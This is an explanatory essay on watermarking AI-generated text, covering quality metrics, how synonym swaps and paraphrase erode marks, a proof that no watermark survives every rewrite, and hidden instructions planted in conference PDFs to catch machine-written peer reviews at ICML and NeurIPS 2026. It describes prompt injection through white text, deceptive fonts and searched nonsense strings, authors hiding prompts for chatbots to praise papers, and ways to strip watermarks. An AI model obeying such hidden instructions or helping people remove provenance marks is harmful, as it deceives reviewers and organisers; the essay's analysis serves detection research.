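A judge can overlook even visible faults. The judge gave the gamed acrostics an average score of 4.76, compared with 4.82 for the untrained model's answers. The acrostics' perplexity was 3.89, slightly better than the untrained model's 4.13. Neither measure would have revealed the split words and strange formatting that Liu and colleagues saw when they looked at the text.

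The comparison with human writing isn't reassuring either. Liu and colleagues describe the marked texts as comparable in quality to human and unmarked text, and even the strained initial-letter answers scored slightly higher than the human ones. But the human answers were Reddit posts, and the judge was told to reward complete coverage of the question and correct grammar. A casual two-paragraph explanation can lose points for both even if it is what the person asking wanted. The fairer comparison is with the same model's unmarked text, which scored 0.71 points higher than the initial-letter answers.

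A judge may also favour its own company's models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that most models rate their own answers too highly and that smaller models tend to do so more. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in ICWBench, is a small OpenAI model, and it gave the three GPT-5.4 models the top three scores on every instruction. But OpenAI's two open models scored in the lower half each time, so the GPT-5.4 answers may simply have been better. Such bias matters when ranking companies, but much less when comparing one model's marked and unmarked answers.

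Perplexity has the opposite weakness, because it rises with any unusual wording, good or bad. If a watermark replaces one token in ten with a token that is ten times less probable, perplexity rises by 26%, so some increase is a direct effect of the watermark. Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it. Qwen3-235B's answers to the token-list prompt had a perplexity of 2.8 when measured with Qwen3-235B itself and 4.3 when measured with Nemotron.

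This makes it hard to judge how much the training method lowers quality. After both training stages, Qwen3-14B's perplexity was higher than the untrained model's by 92% on token lists, 41% on initial letters and 52% on acrostics, while its judge scores hardly changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that quality held up, and the new perplexities, between 5 and 6.3, are lower than GPT-5.4's on the same tasks. But the untrained Qwen3-14B mostly ignored the instructions, so the increase shows that carrying the watermark made its wording less predictable.

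Agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same predictable wording can improve both scores. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that model judges favour low-perplexity text more than human raters do. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and perplexity, so the overlap is only partial. When both measures worsen sharply, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro on initial letters, the loss of quality is almost certainly real.

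Human ratings would help most in judging quality, but neither of Liu and colleagues' studies includes any. In Zhao and colleagues' 2023 test, crowd workers rated marked and unmarked text almost equally. However, the marked text was generated with a moderate bias applied during decoding, so the result is little evidence of how readers would rate text from an instructed model, which may overdo the rule. A better test would show readers who know the subject a marked and an unmarked answer by the same model, without telling them which is which.

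Questions with checkable answers would help too, because a rule about wording can interfere with the task. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal that combined rules about the form of an answer with school arithmetic problems. One model's accuracy fell from 93% to 27%. These rules differed from a watermark instruction, but a tutoring service planning to watermark its answers would need to run the same kind of test.

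## What editing and paraphrase do to each mark

People who pass off machine-written text as their own often change it first, whether by swapping some words, cutting or adding sentences, or asking a second model to reword everything. Simple arithmetic predicts much of the damage these changes do to a word-list or initial-letter watermark. They affect an acrostic differently, because its detector checks only how sentences begin.

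### How editing dilutes a count

In the earlier example, the text has 200 scored tokens and a gamma of 0.25. The detector finds 75 green tokens, where unmarked text would average 50, for a z-score of 4.1. If an editor who does not know the key replaces a random 30% of the tokens, the new ones are green about a quarter of the time, as in unmarked text, so they add nothing to the excess. With a fixed list, the other 70% score as before, so the excess falls from 25 to 17.5 and z falls to about 2.9.

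With a list redrawn from the previous token, a token keeps its score only if the editor has left both it and the token before it alone. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so z falls to about 2.0. In general, if the editor replaces a share r of the tokens and each list depends on the h tokens before it, the average score after editing is

z′ = (1 − r)ʰ⁺¹ z.

The table applies this to a text that starts with a z of 4.1.

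| Share of tokens replaced | Fixed list | List depends on the previous token | List depends on the previous four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

In theory, a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives. After the editor replaces 30% of the tokens, the average score is still above that threshold with the fixed list but below it with either of the others.

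The formula assumes scattered edits. Rewriting only one long paragraph changes the context of just the few unedited tokens right after it, so all three designs lose about the same share of their excess.

A longer text can make up for the loss, because z grows with the square root of the length. A text that keeps a share s of its excess has to be 1/s² times as long to reach its old score. After the 30% edit, the text has to be about twice as long with a fixed list and just over four times as long with a list redrawn from the previous token.

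Deleting words weakens a fixed-list watermark less than replacing them does, because deletion leaves the proportion of green tokens unchanged. If the editor deletes a random 30% of the 200 tokens, the remaining 140 contain 52.5 green ones on average, compared with 35 in unwatermarked text, and z is about 3.4.

Adding unmarked text also dilutes the signal. If someone puts the 200 marked tokens into a document with 600 human-written ones, the excess is still 25, but the standard deviation doubles and z falls to 2.0. A detector could test each paragraph separately, though it would need a stricter threshold to allow for the extra tests.

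### Which edits break an acrostic

An editor can change any word in a sentence without affecting an acrostic, as long as the sentence still starts with the same letter. Deleting, merging, splitting or reordering sentences damages the mark, and so does changing their first letters.

Suppose an editor joins the fourth and fifth of 15 sentences with "and". The fifth letter disappears, and the ten letters after it move up one place. A detector that compared the two strings position by position would lose 11 of its 15 matches. Liu and colleagues use measures designed for such shifts. The edit distance rises only from 0 to 1, and the longest common subsequence falls only from 15 to 14.

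Moving large blocks of text does much more damage, especially to the edit distance. If an editor moves the last seven sentences ahead of the first eight and the letters are all different, the edit distance is 14, no better than a random order would give on average. The longest common subsequence is still eight, compared with between five and six for a random order. So a detector using the common subsequence would still have some evidence of a watermark, while one using the edit distance would have none.

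### Prompted marks after three kinds of edit

In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested how well their prompted marks survive editing. They replaced 30% of the words with synonyms, deleted 30% at random, or had ChatGPT paraphrase the text. The table compares the results for texts by o3-mini with those for the two methods that rewrite finished text. The first four columns give detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

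| Mark | Unedited | Synonyms | Deletion | Paraphrase | AUC after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 93.0% | 9.2% | 19.8% | 43.4% | 0.924 |
| Initial letters | 99.0% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 21.8% | 0.887 |
| Acrostic | 100% | 100% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 0.922 |
| PostMark | 80.2% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 35.6% | 0.841 |
| Synonym substitution | 99.2% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 1.6% | 0.557 |

The word list did worst when synonyms replaced some of the words, because Liu and colleagues replaced only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and every word on their list is a verb, an adjective or an adverb. If those four classes make up half of a text, replacing 30% of all its words means replacing 60% of the words in those classes, and so about 60% of the green words. That is twice as many as random replacement would remove, and few of the synonyms are on the list.

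In the earlier example, an unmarked 300-word text had about nine green words, and a text needed about 17 to be flagged at a 1% false positive rate. A marked text with 25 green words would keep about ten after this edit. Even with a few green synonyms added by chance, it would still have fewer than 17.

The deletion result is harder to explain, since deleting words should leave the proportion of green words about the same. The test may in effect have compared green-word counts in the shortened texts with counts in full-length human texts. A text with 22 green words would keep about 15, which is below the threshold of 17. The published formula would not cause this, because it scores shorter texts higher whenever fewer than one word in five is green. The 19.8% may therefore understate how well a word list survives deletion when the detector correctly adjusts for length.

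The initial-letter mark survives both word-level edits because it starts with a large margin and every word counts towards the score. If 195 of 300 words begin with green letters, against an expected 150, z is 5.2. Randomly replacing 30% of the words would lower it to 3.6, and randomly deleting 30% would lower it to about 4.3, both well above the 2.33 threshold. The synonym test also left words such as "the" and "of" unchanged, and these carry part of the mark.

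Paraphrase removes most of this advantage, probably because the mark depends on strained wording. If a model avoids "the" and "that" and writes "attempted alternate avenues", a paraphraser will tend to restore ordinary English. An edit that makes the prose more natural can therefore weaken the watermark even if the editor doesn't know it is there.

The acrostic survived synonym replacement completely but lost more than half of its detections after random deletion. If the deletion program treats a full stop as part of the word before it, deleting a sentence's last word also merges that sentence with the next. A sentence then keeps its initial only if its first word and the previous sentence's last word both survive, which happens 49% of the time. Deleting a sentence's first word can also leave it starting with a lowercase letter, and some sentence-splitting programs would miss the boundary.

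Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the synonym-substitution mark, because each of its bits depends on a pair of neighbouring words and a paraphraser keeps few pairs intact.

### Are these marks robust?

After one paraphrase, with the false-positive rate set at 1%, the detector missed nearly half of the acrostics, more than half of the texts with a word list and nearly four in five of the texts marked with initial letters. Liu and colleagues describe all three prompted marks as fairly robust, with high detectability even after paraphrase. The AUCs of 0.887 to 0.924 support that description, but these miss rates do not.

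The AUCs are higher because they also reflect looser thresholds. At a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught 74.6% of the paraphrased texts marked with a word list, 67.8% of those marked with initial letters and 78.8% of those marked with an acrostic.

The paper also claims that initial letters outperform the two rewriting methods under every edit. This is true when measured by AUC, but after paraphrase, at a 1% false-positive rate, PostMark detected 35.6% of texts and initial letters detected 21.8%. Initial letters and acrostics can fairly be called robust to synonym swaps, but none of the three marks can be called robust to rewording by a chatbot.

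The word list may also seem to survive paraphrase partly because the score reflects the general style of machine prose. When GPT-4o-mini wrote reviews from papers with a hidden word-list instruction, the AUC was 0.889 before paraphrase and 0.887 after it. ChatGPT's paraphrase should have removed at least some of the listed words, but it would hardly change a score that came partly from style, because ChatGPT probably writes in a similar style.

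Liu and colleagues applied the same three edits to o3-mini's reviews of papers that contained a hidden instruction. The table again gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Mark from a hidden instruction | Synonyms | Deletion | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 2.0% | 9.0% | 55.8% |
| Initial letters | 80.6% | 83.4% | 10.6% |
| Acrostic | 95.0% | 40.8% | 44.8% |

The pattern is much the same, except that the word list did best after paraphrase. For this test, a model first chose listed words that suited a review of the paper, so a paraphraser may have had less reason to change them.

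### Repeated and heavier rewriting

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues tested heavier edits on answers from Qwen3-14B, the open model they had trained to follow watermark instructions. They paraphrased the answers up to three times, translated them into French and back, or summarised them and then expanded the summaries to full length. This time they reported the results as AUCs.

| Edit | Token list | Initial letters | Acrostic |
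|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| One paraphrase | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.873 |
| Two paraphrases | 0.911 | 0.962 | 0.850 |
| Three paraphrases | 0.853 | 0.872 | 0.796 |
| French and back | 0.932 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
| Summary, then expansion | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.597 |

Translation did the least damage to all three marks. A translator usually keeps the sentence order and often uses the same common words. But in Niess and Kern's older test, translating the text into Spanish and back cut detection of their acrostic from 92% to 42%, so the quality of the translation may matter a lot.

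Summarizing the text drops and merges sentences, and expanding the summary adds new sentences with new openings. This left the acrostic's AUC at 0.597, not much better than guessing. The initial-letter mark held up much better, at 0.887, perhaps because many of the original words remain in the summary and the expanded text.

Two of the marks scored higher after two paraphrases than after one. The increase must come from chance or from the paraphraser's own style, because a paraphraser without the key cannot restore a secret pattern. Small gaps between the AUCs in the table therefore mean little.

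After a single paraphrase, 55% of the token-list answers, 37% of those with initial letters and 39% of the acrostics fell below the detection threshold for 1% false positives. Before the paraphrase, the detector missed between 0.4% and 5.9%. The paraphrased answers lost little of their content, which a model judge scored at about 4.95 out of 5 for preservation.

These rates look better than those for o3-mini in 2025, especially for initial letters, where the detector caught 63% of the paraphrased answers, compared with 22% in 2025. Training may have taught the model a milder preference that reads naturally, leaving a paraphraser less to correct. But the 2026 rate would probably be lower if it were measured against human writing, as the 2025 rate was.

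An adaptive attack designed to remove watermarks pushed more than 97% of the answers below the threshold, but the judge's average score for surviving content fell to about 3.5.

### The proof that no watermark survives every rewrite

Liu and colleagues relate this trade-off to a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that strong watermarks are impossible. A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. The proof covers every kind of watermark, including those not yet invented, but it depends on assumptions about the attacker and the detector.

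The attacker must be able to judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt, and to make small random changes that often preserve its quality. A feasible number of these changes must be enough to turn one good answer into practically any other. The detector must also rarely flag a good answer chosen without regard to the key, which is true of any usable detector.

From these assumptions the argument is short. The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the text is still good and undoes it if not, then repeats the process. In effect, the text wanders at random among the good answers. After enough steps, where it ends up hardly depends on where it started, so it is close to a random good answer. Let α be the share of random good answers that the detector flags, and let η measure how far the final text's distribution still is from that of a random good answer. The chance that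 the detector flags the final text is then at most

α + η.

More steps make η smaller, so the detection rate approaches the false positive rate. The attacker doesn't need the key or need to know how the watermark works. They also don't need a model as good as the one that wrote the text, since judging an answer and making small changes to it can be easier than writing it.

The most debatable assumption is that a series of the small changes can turn one good answer into almost any other. A request for an essay about sustainable cities has a vast number of good answers, and small changes can plausibly connect many of them. A request for a faithful translation of a poem has far fewer, and small changes to one might not lead to the others. But a text with so few acceptable wordings also leaves little room for a watermark.

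The attack in the proof preserves the text's quality but not necessarily its meaning, so the attacker may end up with a good essay that makes different points. This matters to someone who wants to keep a specific argument, but not to a student who only needs a passable essay. It fits the 2026 result, where near-total removal of the watermark also removed a good deal of the content.

The proof means that a school or conference can't count on a watermark to catch a determined person. Removing the mark may still be hard, because the attacker may need a great many changes and has to check the quality after each one. The proof also doesn't affect the chance of catching someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged. Ordinary paraphrasing is the more serious problem in practice, because it takes one request and already keeps a large share of the texts from being detected.

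### The marks companies adopted under the EU AI Act

Edits matter more now that the largest AI companies mark their text to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* explains that the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to make generated text identifiable in a machine-readable way. This requirement is in Article 50 and, according to Information Age, took effect on 2 August 2026, with an exception for very short text. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply, and United Nations University notes that the code excludes passages under 200 tokens.

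Anthropic signed the code in July 2026, one of about 190 signatories. It marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models as old as Claude Opus 3 among those that now carry the mark. With six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings. One of these settings, the temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a very low temperature, the model nearly always picks its most likely word, so the key can hardly affect the choice.

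In Claude's watermark, the key and the few preceding words determine each random choice, so "grey" may be chosen in one sentence and "overcast" in the next. This makes the pattern much harder to find by counting words than that of a fixed word list, which favours the same words throughout.

As with a redrawn green list, changing one word also spoils the scores of the next few, so the same arithmetic applies.

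Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it. It argues that once a rewrite has changed every word, it is debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. This argument is less convincing when another AI model does the paraphrasing, because the model can change nearly every word without a person writing any of the text. Anthropic gives no detection rate for edited or unedited text in either of its two explanations.

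OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, also adds a statistical signal to the choice of words. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's test results at a target of 1% false positives. The detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) about psychology, and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, which leaves less freedom in the choice of words. When a quarter of the words changed, detection fell to 17%.

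The arithmetic predicts a drop this steep for a mark that depends on preceding words. If the z-scores of marked passages have a standard deviation of 1, a detection rate of 80% implies an average z of about 3.2. The table shows how replacing a random quarter of the tokens would affect such a mark.

| The mark at each token depends on | Average z after editing | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
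| No preceding tokens (fixed list) | 2.4 | 52% |
| One preceding token | 1.8 | 29% |
| Two preceding tokens | 1.3 | 16% |
| Four preceding tokens | 0.8 | 6% |

The reported 17% is closest to the calculated result for two preceding tokens, which fits Carmona and colleagues' report that OpenAI's scheme takes its key from the last few tokens. The match is too rough to show how many, because real scores vary more from text to text than the calculation assumes, and the 17% may come from passages of another length. The table still suggests that a fixed list of the same initial strength would survive this edit about three times as often.

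The initial-letter mark also gave a better result than OpenAI's, with a detection rate of 97.4% after 30% of the words were replaced. But those texts were about twice as long as OpenAI's 200-token passages, and the mark lowered o3-mini's quality score by 0.71 points out of 5. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people can hardly accept such a loss in quality, so it has to use a weaker signal, which editing can more easily make undetectable.

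For a text of unknown origin, whether it was watermarked at all may matter more than how it was edited. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, by default only for eligible users in the EU. According to Rijo, the watermark is off by default for developers elsewhere, but they can turn it on for their own products. An answer that a student in Canada copies from ChatGPT would therefore normally have no watermark.

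Paraphrasing text with a model that watermarks its output also adds a new watermark. If someone asks Claude to reword an essay that carries an initial-letter mark, the rewrite weakens that mark but adds Claude's own, because Claude chooses the new words. Claude also leaves its mark when it translates human-written text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) lists proofreading and formatting as other ways human writing could set off the detector, though Anthropic says a light proofread may leave too few changes to register.

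Only someone with access to the company's detector can find this second mark. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions. OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use its detector, and does not make it available on the public web because it can miss watermarks and produce false positives.

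## Hidden word instructions in papers sent for peer review

A conference that suspects reviewers of pasting in chatbot text can't rely on AI companies' watermarks, because it may have no access to the detectors and much chatbot text isn't watermarked. But it controls the PDF that each reviewer receives, so organisers can add an instruction to use particular words, written in white on a white page or in a tiny font so that a person reading the paper sees nothing unusual. If a reviewer uploads the file to a chatbot, the model may follow the instruction while writing the review. If the reviewer submits that text, the organisers can check it for those words.

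Authors could also hide such an instruction, but Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that organisers should do this instead, because an author may want to pass off an unfavourable review as machine-written. Some authors have instead hidden instructions for a chatbot to praise their paper. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML, a large machine-learning conference, called this scientific misconduct and compared it to trying to bribe a reviewer. In the same statement, ICML accepted hidden prompts that only detect machine reviewing.

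### Word lists, letters and acrostics in hidden text

Liu and colleagues tested their prompted marks this way on papers from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. They added the instruction to the end of each paper and had a model review the whole paper. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, next to the earlier results for an open instruction.

| Mark | o3-mini, open instruction | o3-mini, hidden in a paper | GPT-4o-mini, hidden in a paper |
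|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 93.0% | 97.4% | 5.4% |
| Initial letters | 99.0% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| Acrostic | 100% | 98.2% | 0.2% |

With o3-mini, putting a long paper before the instruction made little difference. The word list even did better than before, probably because the list was much shorter. The full list is too long to hide in a PDF, so a model first picked words from it that would suit a review of the paper. The hidden instruction asked for all of these words, rather than as many as possible.

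Honest reviewers could be wrongly flagged because they may also use words that suit a review of the paper. To limit this, organisers would have to set the threshold using human reviews of similar papers.

A bigger problem is that even a low false-positive rate would produce many false accusations at a large conference. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that ICML 2026 received roughly 53,000 reviews from people who were not allowed to use a language model. If all of these reviewers followed the rule, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would still wrongly flag about 530 reviews. To expect fewer than one false accusation, the organisers would need a false-positive rate below 1 in 53,000, and measuring a rate that low would require an even larger collection of old reviews.

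### Forcing a phrase instead of a tendency

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. Their hidden instruction is to include one specific phrase, which the organisers draw at random from a large set. The detector only has to check whether the review contains that phrase.

They tried three kinds of phrase. One is an invented citation at the start of the review, made from one of 9,999 common American surnames and a year from 2014 to 2024. Another is a fixed opening phrase, which a program assembles by choosing from a few alternatives for each part. The last is a technical term in quotation marks, taken from the 1,000 rarest keywords in papers submitted to ICLR 2024.

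The models were GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each reviewed up to 100 ICLR papers that had the instruction in white text at the end. The table shows the range of results across models and how often the phrase remained after another model paraphrased the review.

| Phrase | Example | Possible phrases | Reviews with the phrase | Kept after paraphrase |
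|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | "Following Baker et al. (2018), this paper" | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% |
| Opening | "This paper explores the key aspect" | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% |
| Technical term | A rare keyword in quotation marks | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% |

The citation did best on both counts. Rao and colleagues put it at the start of the review because models follow instructions about the start of an answer more reliably. A paraphraser usually keeps names, years and quoted terms, since changing them would change the content. By comparison, the detector found only 11% to 56% of Liu and colleagues' hidden-instruction marks after a paraphrase.

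Anyone can easily find white text by selecting the whole page, so Rao and colleagues also tried less obvious hiding places. A PDF can use a special font that shows the reader one sentence while software extracts a different one. In a small trial with an unreadable symbol font, this worked in 87% to 100% of cases with OpenAI's models but almost never with Gemini. Small print in French worked in 92% to 97% of cases for citations but rarely for the other two kinds, probably because the models translated the phrase.

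Rao and colleagues also used a computer to search for strings of apparent nonsense that make a model produce the chosen citation. After the longest search, 85% to 100% of reviews by two older open models contained the citation. The search needs access to the model's internals, and they leave open whether such strings would work on a commercial chatbot.

A reviewer can ask the language model to look for hidden instructions, but this usually fails. When Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a paper contained hidden text that would influence a review, it spotted the instruction in 3% to 19% of papers, depending on the kind of phrase, and in some of those cases it still included the phrase in the review. Cutting off the last page is more effective because it removes the instruction. Putting the instruction in the middle of the paper prevents this, but the instruction then worked only 46% of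 the time for a citation in the special font and 21% for an opening in white text.

### Why a random draw protects reviewers

Suppose that the organisers have a set of N possible phrases and that an honest review happens to contain m of them. The organisers draw one phrase at random, and the reviewer writes without knowing which. The chance that the review contains the drawn phrase is

m / N.

Only the draw is random in this calculation, so the formula holds even if the reviewer has an unusual style, writes English as a second language or has picked up phrases from chatbots. With a word list or a style classifier, organisers have to learn from old reviews how honest people write, and a reviewer who writes differently may trigger a false alarm every time.

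The formula gives little protection to a review that contains a large share of the phrases, and a review that contained all of them would always match. Rao and colleagues therefore set a limit, k, and never flag a review with more than k phrases from the set. This keeps the chance of a false match at or below k/N for any honest review.

The number of false matches depends heavily on the size of the set from which the term or citation is drawn. Human reviews from ICLR 2024 contained an average of 4.7 of the 1,000 technical terms, so a randomly drawn term would appear in about 0.47% of them, which makes about 130 false matches among the 28,028 reviews in the collection. The same reviews contained an average of only 0.025 of the 109,989 citations, so a randomly drawn citation would be expected to produce about 0.006 false matches in the whole collection.

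### Controlling errors across a whole conference

The relevant figure for a conference is the chance of wrongly flagging even one review, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. The usual way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among all tests. With a 1% limit and 28,000 reviews, each review would get an error allowance of 1 in 2.8 million. But a review that contains a single citation from the set has a 1 in 109,989 chance of matching by chance, which exceeds that allowance, so the corrected test could never flag anyone.

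Rao and colleagues share out the allowance differently. Most human reviews contain none of the citations and so have no chance of a false match. If review i contains mᵢ phrases from the set, the chance of at least one false match in the whole conference is at most

(m₁ + m₂ + … ) / N.

To keep this below a limit α, the organisers only need to check that the total number of occurrences is at most αN. With 109,989 citations and a limit of 1%, that allows about 1,100 occurrences. The human reviews from ICLR 2024 contained about 700. If the total is too high, the organisers set aside some reviews or common phrases until it is low enough. They must do this without looking at which phrase belongs to which paper, because otherwise the draw would not be random with respect to the reviews they test.

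Rao and colleagues tested how many of 100 marked reviews they could detect among the human reviews from ICLR 2024. With citations and a 1% limit, the test caught all 100 and flagged no human review. With a 0.1% limit, it caught 92. The smaller sets did badly under the 1% limit, with the test catching 4% of reviews marked with openings and none marked with technical terms. The 1,200 openings allow only 12 occurrences in total, so the organisers would have to set aside most of the reviews that begin with one.

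### Two phrases from 170,000

ICML 2026 used a version of this method with a larger set of phrases. The organisers of its review process compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper and hid an instruction in the PDF to use both in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

The number of possible pairs is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion.

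Suppose a wordy human review contains 50 phrases from the dictionary. These form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so the chance that the drawn pair is among them is 1,225 in 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 12 million. If only one phrase were drawn, the chance would be 50 in 170,000, or 1 in 3,400.

The difference determines whether a conference can act on the result. If all 53,000 reviews contained 50 phrases each, a test for one phrase would wrongly flag about 16 reviews, while a test for two would have about a 1 in 220 chance of wrongly flagging any.

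Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the actual chance of even one false match was 1 in 10,000. This would be expected if honest reviews averaged about 27 pairs each, roughly the number in a review with eight of the phrases. The organisers of most other watermark tests could not claim this, because their error rates depend on how people write.

The calculation covers only chance matches. A reviewer who discovered the instruction and quoted it in a complaint would also use both phrases, so a person checked every flagged review for explanations like this.

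Each paper has one pair, which is the same for all its reviewers. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because honest reviewers don't know the pair and the conference-wide formula doesn't require the reviews to be independent.

### What happened at ICML 2026

ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned it at every stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their paper. According to Agarwal and colleagues, every reviewer under Policy A had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

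Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers tested the hidden instruction on leading models, and most followed it more than 80% of the time. In March 2026 they announced that they had found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under Policy A, about 1% of all reviews and 1.5% of those under the ban. They deleted these reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool for breaking the rule in more than half of their reviews, and deleted the rest of those reviewers' reviews.

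They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. ICML requires some authors to review other people's papers in return for having their own considered, and 398 of the 506 flagged reviewers were in this group. Their own submissions were the ones rejected. The other 108 lost their reviews but no paper. (The first version of the announcement wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers.)

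### Why 795 does not measure total use

A review counted among the 795 only if the reviewer uploaded the PDF, the model followed the instruction, and both phrases remained in the submitted text. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases. The trick was also publicly known for almost the whole review period. Aiersilan and colleagues point out a similar gap with hidden instructions in homework, since a student who retypes the question doesn't pass the hidden text to the chatbot.

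Models failing to follow the hidden instruction would explain little of the shortfall. If they had failed one time in five, the true number of such reviews would be about 1,000, still under 2% of those covered by the ban. In most of the missing cases, reviewers probably edited the text, avoided the hidden instruction or used a model without copying its answer.

Kim and colleagues provide two other measures. After the review process ended, they ran an anonymous survey of reviewers, excluding those the organisers had caught. They also ran Pangram, the commercial style classifier, on 500 reviews from each of two groups of reviewers whom ICML had randomly assigned to a policy.

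| Measure | Under the ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as machine-written or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

These rows measure different things. The survey counts people who used a model for any purpose, including to explain a proof. Pangram classifies the finished text by its style and may count a human review that a model has polished. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five other detectors often classed polished human reviews as machine-written.

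Only 1,486 people answered the survey, and award-winning reviewers were overrepresented. But people have little reason to falsely admit to breaking a rule, so the true share of rule-breakers is probably well above 1.5%.

Under Policy B, which gave reviewers limited permission to use models, 16.2% of surveyed reviewers said that a model had drafted an outline or part of their review. This is close to the use that the hidden instruction is meant to catch, but the phrases appeared in only 2.9% of that group's reviews. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one counts people and the other reviews, and a reviewer may have rewritten the model's draft. They still suggest that the test misses most machine drafting.

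The 795 is a reliable minimum, but the total could be much higher, so it doesn't show that 98.5% of reviewers kept their promise.

### NeurIPS 2026 and the repeated prompt

NeurIPS, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, also put hidden instructions in its papers in 2026. Its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) told reviewers to use a language model only on papers where the conference specifically allowed it, and to use only the model it supplied. Reviewers soon noticed the hidden text, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

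Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which made some of the prompts visible. He assumed the first paper's authors had planted the prompt and initially rejected the paper. Then he found hidden text in a second paper, saw other reviewers discussing it on Reddit and withdrew his objection.

His suspicion was reasonable, because the NeurIPS handbook forbids authors from using prompt injections, and a reviewer can't tell from the hidden text who put it there. Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. The organising committee said it told every reviewer who reported a prompt not to penalise the paper, but this can't help when a reviewer noticed the prompt but didn't report it.

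Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the reviewers' copy of her own paper. The Transmitter quotes telltale phrases including "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". If "the same prompt" means the phrases were also the same, then NeurIPS, unlike ICML, did not draw new phrases for each paper.

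Sharing phrases would weaken the protection for honest reviewers. Both quoted phrases are natural in a review. If 2% of honest reviews contained one of them, 0.5% contained the other, and the two occurred independently, one review in 10,000 would contain both. That would produce about five false matches among 50,000 reviews. At ICML, the chance of even one false match was 1 in 10,000.

The errors would also affect the same reviewers repeatedly. A reviewer who habitually uses both phrases could match in every review they write, and would look like one of the worst offenders under ICML's rule for repeat offenders. If each paper had a new random pair, the same habit would rarely produce even one match.

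Even using one pair of phrases for all papers, drawn at random from a huge dictionary, would not fully solve this. The expected number of false matches would be the same as with a separate draw for each paper, but a pair of common phrases would produce many. Once reviewers discuss the phrases on Reddit, the organisers can also no longer assume that honest reviewers don't know them.

The only evidence that NeurIPS shared its phrases is one reviewer's account of five papers. The committee declined to discuss the prompts in detail, saying that this would make them less effective, so outsiders can't check how it chose the phrases or what error rate it expected. The Transmitter's article, published in the week before ICML met in July 2026, gives no count of NeurIPS reviewers caught.

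### The dispute over trust

Auer objects mainly on moral grounds. He wrote on LinkedIn that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". He also thinks conferences should discuss how reviewers may use AI instead of prohibiting it. Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that may filter out some bad reviews but doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible point of failure.

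Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and is one of Rao's co-authors, replies that the method is "viable and feasible" and that researchers gave it "overwhelming support". He says people were tired of reviewers who copied and pasted machine-written reviews without any effort. Shah is defending his own method, but some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey also praised it.

The objection about bad faith is weaker at ICML because reviewers had agreed to the ban, nobody who insisted on using a model had to accept it, and 29% of the main-track papers came from authors who had asked for it. Checking whether people keep a promise that others rely on doesn't presume that most of them will break it. The confusion at NeurIPS is harder to defend because it could harm authors who had done nothing wrong.

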